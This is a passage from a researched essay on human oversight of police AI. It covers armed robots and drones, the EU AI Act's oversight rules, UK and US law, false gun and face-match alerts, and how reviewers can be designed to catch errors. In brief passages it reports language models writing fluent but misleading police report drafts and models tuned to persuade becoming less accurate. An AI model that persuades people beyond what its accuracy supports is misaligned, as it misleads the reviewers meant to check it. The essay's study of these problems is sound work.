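| Dallas robot (2016) | Nothing beyond obeying commands | Where it goes and when the explosive goes off | It stops, with a live explosive attached |
| San Francisco's robots (2022 policy, reversed) | The same | A senior commander approves deadly force, and an operator carries it out | The same, if it carries an explosive |
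| Axon's Taser drone (paused) | Keeps itself in the air and helps with aiming | Whether to fire | Unknown, as the project stopped before any force used it |
| School drone with pepper projectiles | Keeps itself in the air | A distant pilot steers and fires | The school loses its defence, possibly in the middle of an attack |
| Drone sent to an emergency call | Flies to the address | Whether to launch, where to look, what to tell officers | It usually flies home or lands, and officers lose the picture |

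Flying home is a safe default for a camera drone that loses its link to its operator, because the drone does no harm by leaving. An armed machine has no equally safe default. If it stops, someone may reach the weapon, and if it continues without its operator, it has unintentionally become an autonomous weapon.

School drones appeal mainly because they are fast, but that speed would also be the main problem after a false alert. At Kenwood, a drone that reached Taki Allen within seconds of the alert would have arrived well before anyone recognised that the supposed gun was a bag of crisps. The pilot would have been the only remaining check, looking through a moving camera at a boy the system had just identified as a gunman.

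### Why policing needs stricter control than war

Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the control they want people to keep over weapons. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013. It includes the word "meaningful" because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't really control the weapon.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the reasons that ought to matter to the people in charge. A drone that fires at a man after he has put down his knife fails this condition. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. An operator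 who sees only a red box marked "threat" does not meet this condition, even if they give the order to fire.

Much of this debate is about war, but the law for police is stricter. In war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no danger at that moment, unless the fighter has surrendered or is out of action. The proportionality test in war compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. Police may use force only if nothing milder would work, and the force must be proportionate to the danger that the particular person poses. United Nations principles adopted in 1990 allow officers to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

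Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016) that the decision to use force against a person requires human judgement about that case. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) adds that a machine would have difficulty detecting the small signs that show whether someone is dangerous, and could not calm the person down as a good officer might.

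The stricter rule affects how long human control has to last. Suppose a man with a knife is walking towards a bystander, and a drone operator approves a shock. Two seconds later, the man drops the knife. The approval was lawful, but the shock is no longer necessary, so someone must still be able to stop the drone. A shock that the machine delivers later, when it gets a clear shot, does not meet the police standard even though a human approved it.

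As defenders of police robots rightly point out, none of the machines in the table chooses its own targets, so the case against fully autonomous weapons does not directly apply to any of them. The remote operator who makes the decision is more like the detective with a blurry still, because the operator may be working from a poor picture and a frightening message from someone else.

### What distance does for an officer

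The best argument for remote machines is that fear and haste cause some police shootings. An officer standing a few metres from a man with something in his hand may have a second to decide whether to shoot. An officer watching through a robot's camera can wait, because the worst the man can do is damage the robot. In the drift diffusion example, requiring more evidence before deciding made mistaken shootings less likely, and officers at a screen usually have time to wait for that evidence.

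In September 2016, a robot helped Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies end a standoff without gunfire. The deputies had surrounded an armed man who was lying behind a mound of earth in the desert. While a helicopter and officers with loudspeakers held his attention, a bomb disposal robot approached from behind and took his rifle, and he surrendered. Two months earlier, Dallas police had killed someone using the same general type of robot.

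Camera drones can also prevent an armed response. Police in Chula Vista say that drones have let them avoid sending a patrol car to thousands of calls. If a drone reached a reported gunman first and showed a child with a toy, it could make officers less likely to shoot, as the true message about a mobile phone did in Taylor's experiment. The drone would have to show the object clearly, because a phone seen from above in poor light can look like a gun.

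Distance also removes self-defence, one of the usual legal grounds for deadly force, because a robot has no life to protect. If the suspect can reach only the robot, police need to show a threat to somebody else to justify killing him. Dallas police believed the gunman posed such a threat, since he had already murdered five people and said he had planted bombs. Critics replied that he was cornered and that police could have kept waiting. The robot made both waiting and killing him easier, because officers did not have to approach him.

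Axon's ethics board worried that police armed with weapons meant not to kill might use force more often, even if each use was gentler. Sending officers into a room is dangerous and expensive, which discourages commanders from doing it over something minor. A drone with a Taser removes much of that danger and expense, so police might use force where they would once have talked or left.

Unarmed robots and drones can provide most of the benefit of keeping officers at a distance. A robot can carry a phone to a barricaded man, and a drone can keep watch while officers stay behind cover. The exception is an attack already in progress, when waiting leads to deaths and an armed drone might arrive before any officer. The makers of school drones have this situation in mind, but it also gives the pilot the least time to notice that a supposed gun is a harmless object, such as a bag of crisps.

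## Rules that require a human decision

Most laws and guidance on police AI require a person to decide before police act on an AI system's output. Baltimore County had such a requirement, and three of its reviewers made the right decision within two minutes of the alert at Kenwood. How well such a rule works depends on who must decide, when, with what information, and with what power to stop the system.

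### The person at the screen

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote facial recognition and several tools that police use to assess people or evidence. The Act's rule on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission, official online text), requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

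The article mentions automation bias but requires only that the maker enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and awareness is a weak remedy. Johnson and colleagues told officers that warnings of a weapon could be wrong, but false warnings still made the officers slower to recognize harmless objects.

The stop button halts the AI system, but it doesn't stop a patrol car already on its way to a school. Article 14 doesn't clearly require a way to reach everyone who has acted on an alert, and Kenwood's reviewers didn't have one.

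The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the maker and the regulator. Article 14 also gives a reviewer the means to stop a single bad output.

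### A second reviewer, unless the user is the police

For remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition from a distance, Article 14 specifically requires at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate. A stadium might therefore need two reviewers before acting on a match, while police outside it need only one.

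A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because some innocent people look so much like the suspect that almost anyone would accept the match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one false match in ten is of this kind, and that each reviewer independently accepts one in nine of the others. A single reviewer would then accept 20% of false matches, and two reviewers would both accept about 11%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 4%. Separate checking prevents one reviewer from copying the other, but it doesn't help when the same resemblance misleads both.

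The exemption makes some sense on a street, where a person of interest may be gone before a second reviewer has looked, but much less for a search of stored photographs, where investigators usually have days. The Act leaves it to whoever writes the exempting law to decide whether to distinguish between the two.

### Judges, cameras and the word "solely"

Police in the EU may not use live facial recognition in public places, with three narrow exceptions according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data law. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to counter threats to life or terrorist threats, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must also pass its own law before its police can rely on any of these exceptions.

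A judge or an independent authority then decides. The European Commission's *Recital 35* requires an "express and specific authorisation" for each use, in principle before it begins. In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours. *Article 5* also requires police to assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it later.

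A judge who authorises a deployment never sees the individual alerts, so an officer still has to catch false matches. But the judge can influence how many false matches occur. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a watchlist of 1,000 pictures produced about a tenth as many false alerts as one of 10,000. A judge who questions the length of the list may prevent more errors than anyone does by checking faces carefully.

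The rule for retrospective searches is weaker. Article 26 requires police to seek authorisation before searching for a particular suspect or convicted person, or within 48 hours of doing so. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They do not need authorisation to identify a possible suspect for the first time, as long as the search rests on verifiable facts tied directly to the crime. This exemption seems to cover the search that led Detroit's police to Robert Williams, which began with a real theft and a video of the thief.

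After such a search, the main protection is that police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect "solely" on the system's output. Williams was arrested after a software match and a witness's choice from a line-up. A police lawyer could argue that these were two pieces of evidence, so the arrest wasn't based solely on the match. A defence lawyer would have the better argument in replying that both relied on the same resemblance, but the rule's wording doesn't settle the question.

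Article 26 should at least lead to better records, because police must document each use in the case file and submit annual reports on their use of these systems. If those reports count searches, researchers will have a figure they lack in the United States, where nobody knows how many searches police ran for each known wrongful arrest.

The word "solely" also limits the ban on predicting crimes. The Act forbids AI assessments of the risk that a person will commit an offence if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this doesn't ban all crime forecasting. Maps like PredPol's generally fall outside the ban because they score places rather than people. The ban also exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective facts linked to that crime. Human judgement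 can therefore make an otherwise forbidden tool lawful. An officer's signature under a computer's score should not be enough, because the score contains no such facts.

Ireland and Denmark are exempt from parts of these police bans because they have opt-outs from EU police cooperation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the bans rest on the data protection article of an EU treaty, unlike most of the Act's other bans.

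### What Europe postponed

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned police forces in its report *AI and policing* (2024) that they would need to deactivate any tool the bans covered.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including the police uses. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus does not suspend the bans or any other duty that already applied.

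A European police force already needs outside authorisation to scan a crowd. The EU AI Act does not yet require it to have two people confirm a match, name a trained overseer, or seek authorisation for a retrospective search. In the meantime, an older EU directive on police data gives some protection by restricting fully automated decisions, but this helps little when a detective has approved the match.

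Forces can also delay the new duties by putting systems into service before December 2027. These systems come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A force that installed facial recognition in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

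### Britain's guidance and its missing statute

Britain has no act of Parliament specifically for police facial recognition. Police rely on their general common-law powers, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law.

The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition cameras, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used them unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The court also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had pointed out that an officer checked each match, but the court said this could not replace testing the software, because people also make mistakes,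 particularly when identifying faces.

That reasoning goes further than Article 14 in one respect, since under it a human check doesn't excuse ignorance about the machine. A reviewer who doesn't know that a system makes more mistakes with Black faces can't take that into account.

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, published national guidance on live facial recognition in 2022. A senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises each deployment, including its purpose, place and watchlist. Officers on the street then decide whether to approach anyone the cameras flag. The EU's system has the same two stages, but a judge makes the first decision instead of a police officer. A superintendent probably knows far more about local crime than a judge does, but also works for the organisation that wants to use the cameras.

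In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of British forces, adopted a covenant on AI. Its signatories promise that their use of AI will be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The covenant doesn't specify who must check a given output or when. It also can't govern AI use that chiefs don't know about, as happened with Copilot at West Midlands Police.

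INTERPOL and UNICRI, the United Nations crime research institute, offer police anywhere in the world a voluntary toolkit for responsible AI, with a similar set of principles and a questionnaire for assessing a system's risks. It may help a small force that has no lawyer who understands AI, but a person wrongly arrested can't enforce it.

In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. It asked, among other things, which uses should need permission and who should give it, and proposed a single body to oversee them. The consultation closed in February 2026, but ministers had always expected legislation to take longer. Police meanwhile continue to expand their use of the technology under the existing rules, with *Bridges* as the main check.

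### What Detroit agreed to

The June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit set rules more specific than any in the AI Act. Detroit's police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also may not show a witness the suspect's picture unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.

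This rule closes the gap that the word "solely" leaves open in Europe. The settlement treats the match and the line-up as one piece of evidence, and it requires separate evidence before a witness sees the lookalike. If the rule had existed in 2019, the detective would have needed other evidence placing Williams in or near the shop, and none existed.

The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to review cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement binds only one city, and its police could in principle return to their old practice in 2028.

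A 2024 Maryland law bars police statewide from using a facial recognition result as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that an arrest requires. Police also need evidence that they obtained independently. The law leaves courts to decide whether a line-up pick counts as independent, a question that Detroit's agreement settles in advance.

### Rules for plates, reports and federal agencies

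Under Virginia's law on plate readers, in force since July 2025, an alert is not by itself reasonable suspicion for stopping a car. Before a stop, the officer must either have independent grounds or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's identifying characteristics match the database entry.

That check would have spared Denise Green in San Francisco, whose plate differed from the stolen one by one digit. It would also have caught the error in Joel Feder's case, since his plate had two digits that the database entry lacked. It might not have helped Brittney Gilliam, because her plate number matched the entry, although the entry was for a motorcycle from another state. An officer who read the "or" in Virginia's rule loosely could have confirmed only the number.

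California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, took effect in January 2026. If AI wrote any part of a report, the report must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The force must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings it worked from. Defence lawyers can therefore see which sentences the officer added, changed or left alone. Utah's lighter law, passed in 2025, requires a disclosure and the officer's certification.

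A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The standards include testing before use, trained operators, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. An agency must stop using a tool that falls short unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum covers the FBI but not city police departments or county sheriffs, who make most American arrests. An agency could also argue that a face match was only a lead and therefore not a "principal basis" for a decision.

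The table puts the four questions to these rules.

| Rule | Who decides | At what point | With what information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live facial recognition | A judge or independent authority | Before use, or after an emergency start | The police's reasoned request | Can refuse, and police must then stop |
| EU, retrospective search (from December 2027) | A judge or other authority, but nobody for a first identification | Before use or within 48 hours | The police's request | Can refuse, and police must stop and delete the data |
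| EU, acting on a face match (from December 2027) | Two trained people, unless the law exempts police | Before anyone acts | The match and the system's known limits | Either can reject the match |
| UK guidance, live facial recognition | A senior officer, then an officer on the street | Before deployment, then before approaching anyone | The plan and watchlist, then the pictures and the person | Can refuse the deployment, or let the person go |
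| Detroit settlement | The investigating officers | Before a line-up and before an arrest | Independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime | Must not proceed without it |
| Virginia, plate readers | The officer making the stop | Before the stop | The car compared with the database entry | Must not stop the car on the alert alone |
| California, AI-drafted reports | The officer who signs | Before the report becomes official | The draft and the officer's own knowledge | Can correct or discard the draft |
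| US federal memorandum | Trained staff, then agency leaders | Not fixed for individual outputs | Test results and an impact assessment | The agency must drop a tool that falls short |

The rules from Detroit and Virginia have the strictest information requirements. The reviewer must compare the machine's output with something else, rather than examine the output more closely. Each rule is narrow and probably exists because someone had already seen the error it addresses.

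### Almost nothing covers a gun alert in a school

None of these rules clearly required anything of the people who handled the Kenwood alert. Laws on facial recognition don't apply to a gun detector because it doesn't identify people. The federal memorandum doesn't bind school districts.

EU law is not much clearer. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems doesn't name gun detectors, but it does include systems that dispatch the emergency services or decide which calls come first. A detector that called the police by itself might count as one of these. A detector that only alerts a school guard probably would not, even though the guard may then phone the police.

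In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, settled with Evolv over exaggerated advertising of its scanners, which New York had tried in its subway. The company may no longer make unsupported claims about its products, and it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The settlement protects schools from buying scanners on false promises, but it doesn't help a student after a scanner or camera has raised a false alert.

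That leaves each district's own procedures and its contract with the vendor. Baltimore County's procedure covered all four questions, but only for alerts that reached the police through the official route. Virginia's rule binds the officer who is about to act, however the alert reached them. There appears to be no equivalent rule for gun alerts.

### Can the same rules govern a chatbot?

Most of these rules developed around tools that do one job. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, University of Leeds researchers Relins and Birks (2026) argue that the usual safeguards fail with general-purpose AI, meaning large language models that will attempt any task a user can describe. They released the paper in July 2026, before peer review.

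The argument starts with how people build single-purpose tools. The makers of a face matcher have to define a correct match, collect labelled pictures and count errors, so they produce much of the safety evidence as they build it. A police force that wants a language model to summarise witness statements only has to write a prompt, and can have a working tool the same afternoon without measuring anything.

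The usual tests are then hard to apply. There is no agreed standard for a correct summary, and a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Bias may lie in the choice of words, as when a model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", and comparing error rates doesn't reveal this. The model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Its prose may also persuade reviewers more than it should. Relins and Birks cite a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

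Expert evaluation beforehand doesn't solve this, in their view, because experts have no settled criteria or methods. Reserving strict checks for "high-stakes" uses doesn't help either, because a supervisor may rely on a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger.

One objection to relying on human review is that a reviewer can find an error in the software's analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out. If the reviewer already knows it, the software was unnecessary, and if the reviewer has to work it out, the software has saved no work. A police force therefore can't have both careful review and the time savings.

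California's law is a good test of this because it relies on an officer to review a language model's text. The officer was there and knows much of what the draft should say, but the draft may still be useful because reading a true sentence is quicker than writing one. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to write. If an AI draft makes 30 factual statements and the officer needs ten seconds to check each, the review takes five minutes and saves fifteen. The dilemma is therefore overstated for errors in what the draft states, and also for the imaginary West Ham match.

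The dilemma is much stronger for what a draft leaves out. If the officer has to rewatch a 40-minute recording to check whether the software omitted the suspect's explanation, the review takes longer than writing the report would have. An officer short of time will probably check only the sentences on the page, and the signature that SB 524 requires doesn't show whether the officer also checked the recording. Ian Adams and colleagues found no time saving from AI drafting in their trial. That is consistent with officers checking properly, but it could have other causes.

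Saving the first draft solves part of the accuracy problem. A force can compare drafts with final reports and with the video, and count the false statements that officers corrected and those they missed. This count would not measure tone or emphasis well, but it is more than Relins and Birks suggest is possible. The law works best for the officer who signs the report. Prosecutors and supervisors who read it later were not at the scene, so they still face almost the whole dilemma.

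The paper is also too favorable to single-purpose tools. It acknowledges their poor record in criminal justice, but describes human oversight of them as workable because the reviewer has knowledge that the machine lacks. A detective reviewing a face match often has no such knowledge. The paper also says that a narrow tool's uncertainty comes with a known error rate, but nobody knows that rate for New York's gunshot alerts.

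They recommend that police frameworks set out separately which rules apply to general-purpose AI, and that forces prefer a single-purpose tool where one would do. They also want a pause in the operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested the models on particular police tasks, and an independent regulator with the power to end the pause. A tool counts as general-purpose if any step in it uses a general-purpose model, so the pause would cover Axon's Draft One.

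The pause is hard to reconcile with its proponents' own view that each deployment must generate its own evidence under operational conditions. Police can't generate that evidence if they must have it before they deploy. Trials could avoid this problem if officers wrote their reports as usual while the software drafted separate versions that only researchers saw. The pause would be easier to defend if it allowed such trials.

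The proposed regulator would also be able to require a new evaluation whenever the model changes, a power with no equivalent in SB 524. SB 524 requires officers to name the program, but a vendor can replace the model inside a program without changing the program's name. Officers who have learned over several months which mistakes to look for could then be reviewing drafts from a model that makes different ones.

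## When human oversight works, and how to design for it

Governments usually answer doubts about a police algorithm by promising that a person will check its output. At Kenwood, three people checked the output correctly, and in Detroit, an analyst, a detective and a witness all checked the match that led to Robert Williams's arrest. The checks did not prevent harm in either case, and some critics think such failures should be expected.

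### The case against relying on a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that call for human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

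An agency can avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign the output. Giving people discretion to override the machine often fails because they tend to use it in the wrong cases. American judges, for instance, frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

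Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight broadly agree that reviewers should understand the software, weigh other information and be free to disagree with the output. Judges and police officers can usually disagree already. Explanations of the software's reasoning can make people trust its wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

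One of Green's police examples is a London trial of live facial recognition, in which officers judged matches correct at three times the true rate. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six deployments and analysed 42 matches. Officers judged 26 of them credible but could confirm only eight.

Green also argues that the promise of a human check helps agencies adopt tools that they shouldn't trust. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, so the court needed evidence that judges could tell good scores from bad ones.

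The reviewer is also easy to blame when something goes wrong. After the Williams case became public, Detroit's police chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The system's vendors blamed the officers too. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had put the tool into use, and that the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes this pattern of blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they protect a system's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident they had little control over.

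Elish's first example is Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full while water drained away. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported "human error". The operators did make mistakes, but designers had given them the wrong information and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

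Nicholas Stewart makes a similar argument about Kenwood in *A Doritos Bag, a Police Response and an AI Accountability Crisis*, calling for "accountability from the top, not blame assigned at the bottom". The principal, Catherine Smith, is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have phoned the safety office before contacting a police officer. But as far as the public record shows, she didn't choose who would receive the alerts or design the cancellation notice, which was easy to miss.

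Vendors can create the same problem by selling speed and leaving the checking to the customer. In *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, Jay Stanley (2025) describes an Axon chatbot that answers officers' questions about their force's policies. Axon advertises "instant answers, confident decisions", but tells officers to always verify the answers with the official source. Officers who did so would gain little from the chatbot.

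Stanley, of the ACLU, compares this with the American B-17 bombers of the Second World War. Tired pilots kept crashing on landing because the levers for the flaps and the landing gear looked the same. Blaming the pilots didn't help, but giving the levers different shapes almost eliminated the crashes.

The law professor Jeffrey Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, argues that AI can become an "accountability sink", a way for police to avoid accountability, whether or not they mean it to. Officers can't see how the software reached its answer, and a single confident answer discourages them from looking for others. Automation bias leads them to accept it. If the answer proves wrong, the force can say it relied in good faith on a tool that it couldn't inspect.

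His main example is the arrest of Angela Lipps, which supports his conclusion better than it supports his reasoning. Police admitted "a few errors", including reliance on a "partner agency" that had used AI, so responsibility was spread across two forces and a program. But to prevent the arrest, a detective only had to compare Lipps with the woman in the bank's footage, which didn't require understanding the program.

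### What defenders of oversight can reply

People do catch errors, even in the London trial that Green cites as evidence against human oversight. Officers rejected 16 of the 42 matches. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd, and found that 14 of the remaining 22 were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, or just over half, so their review was useful but could not be relied on to catch every error.

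Green acknowledges a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had information from the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had reasons to disagree with a score.

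Police also make serious mistakes without software. The Innocence Project found that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69% of the first 375 American convictions that DNA evidence overturned. A fair test of a tool compares officers who use it with officers who don't, rather than with a standard of zero errors.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI recommendation. When the recommendation came with a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias, participants' decisions showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone.

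However, the researchers had deliberately balanced the recommendations and used a random number generator to produce the bias figures, so the result doesn't show how people would handle a system that really was biased. It is also better evidence for the tool than for human oversight of it, since people who improve by following good advice may also be misled by bad advice.

Defenders can also say that a court can cross-examine a named officer but not a program. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), it is fair to hold a reviewer morally responsible for the result if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, and control their own actions. A reviewer is effective if and only if they meet these conditions and also want to reduce the risk.

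This account helps identify a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame without having had the power, knowledge or self-control needed for oversight. Kenwood's safety staff knew the alert was false and wanted to stop it, but had no power over a police response they didn't know about. Smith had the power to start that response, but may not have known that the alert had been cancelled. A school district that wants a reviewer to be accountable must first give that person the means to do the job. It should also name whoever chose the tool and decided who would receive its alerts.

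Good intentions are the hardest of these conditions to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about reviewers' screens, suggests that satisfying, meaningful work makes them more likely. But a well-designed screen can't stop a reviewer who wants the match to be right from approving it.

### What a reviewer needs

Independent evidence probably matters most for effective oversight. The staff in Allegheny County and the West Point cadets both had information besides the machine's answer, but a detective with a face match has no such information until somebody checks an alibi or finds a fingerprint.

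Reviewers also need enough time. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017), Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann had volunteers compare pairs of faces at different speeds and found that accuracy fell under time pressure. The volunteers also became more inclined to say that two different people were the same person as the task went on, so a long shift can harm a reviewer's judgement even without time pressure.

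A police force can give staff the authority to stop a system but make that authority tiresome to use. Green notes that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff may override an algorithm. Such rules may discourage careless overrides, but in the annotation experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, people corrected fewer machine errors when correcting them took extra work. For face matches, police could instead require analysts to give written reasons for accepting a candidate and let them reject one with a click.

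A reviewer's habit of refusing depends on how often they see something that should be refused. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In 2014 Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger similarly found that people comparing identity photographs often overlooked mismatches when these were rare.

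Accurate software can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. An officer using London's live facial recognition gets about one false alert in every 200 and may not be ready for it. Staff who review school gun alerts have the opposite problem. They reject nearly every alert, so their most likely mistake is dismissing a real gun.

Some regulators treat frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that human reviewers aren't really checking its output. Frequent agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but a higher disagreement rate is a bad target, because a reviewer told to disagree more often could do so by rejecting correct matches.

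Feedback helps people learn which matches to reject. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (2014), David White and colleagues told volunteers after each pair of faces whether they had been right. Their accuracy improved, and for those who started out badly, the improvement carried over to new faces. A lack of feedback may explain why passport officers in White's other study did no better than students, since people who never learn of their mistakes can repeat them for years. Police soon find out when they stop the wrong person, but usually not when they reject a correct match.

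Each of these five conditions is easy to satisfy alone, but it is hard to satisfy them all at once. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%.

### Design measures and their costs

The table lists eight measures that could help a reviewer or limit the damage when a reviewer fails.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One authorised decision point | Someone outside the review brings in the police | In use in Charles County, Maryland |
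| Cancellations that bind everyone | Police respond to an alert that reviewers have rejected | Proposed |
| Uncertainty in the dispatch wording | "Possible gun" becomes "man with a gun" | Experiments show that wording matters; the specific wording is a proposal |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | The answer shapes what the reviewer notices | Tested in experiments |
| Planted test errors | Reviewers stop looking carefully | Related method tested; in use at airports and in some police software |
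| Drills | A stand-down message gets lost, or officers rush in | Related police training tested; drills for AI alerts are a proposal |
| Published false alert counts | Buyers and the public can't judge the tool | In use for live facial recognition in London |
| Automatic suspension | A force keeps using a failing tool | Proposed; Essex Police chose to pause one |

A single decision point depends entirely on the people who staff it. If they are absent, no one acts on an alert about a real gun. A second person on duty reduces that risk, but many school districts would struggle to pay for one during every evening football practice.

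To make a cancellation binding, the school's system could give each alert a number. Dispatch software would check the alert's status before a car left and again while it was on the way. Police would then act on a forwarded screenshot only if someone could match it to an active alert. This requires connecting the school's software to the police's, which different companies probably supply. A simpler version would have the dispatcher call the safety office, which would add perhaps a minute. Either way, reviewers need a quick way to reopen an alert, because a mistaken cancellation does more harm when it is binding.

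Adding "unconfirmed" to a radio message may not help much, since the officers in Johnson and colleagues' experiment knew that warnings could be wrong and were still misled. Specific facts, like the mention of a mobile phone in Taylor's experiment, seem more likely to help. A dispatcher could say that the alert came from a camera, that nobody has reported a shot, and that the reviewer thinks the object may be a bag. But the longer message takes up radio time, and officers may start to ignore cautions if every alert includes one.

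The evidence is better for having reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had volunteers judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice did more harm when volunteers saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the most effective designs least. Police officers might therefore ask to have the most effective safeguard removed.

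A detective who can't identify a stranger can still write a description before running a face search. The FBI laboratory adopted a similar step for fingerprints after it wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Examiners must now record what they see in the print from the scene before they look at a suspect's. If Fargo's detective had first noted that the woman in the bank's footage had a bare neck, the neck tattoo that Lipps says she has would have stood out.

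To test airport screeners, software has for years inserted pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then shown screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Axon can insert nonsense text into Draft One reports to make officers read them, but Stanley calls Axon's safeguards of "dubious utility" and says that police forces often don't use them. An officer skimming a report can also notice the nonsense and still miss a plausible error about who moved first.

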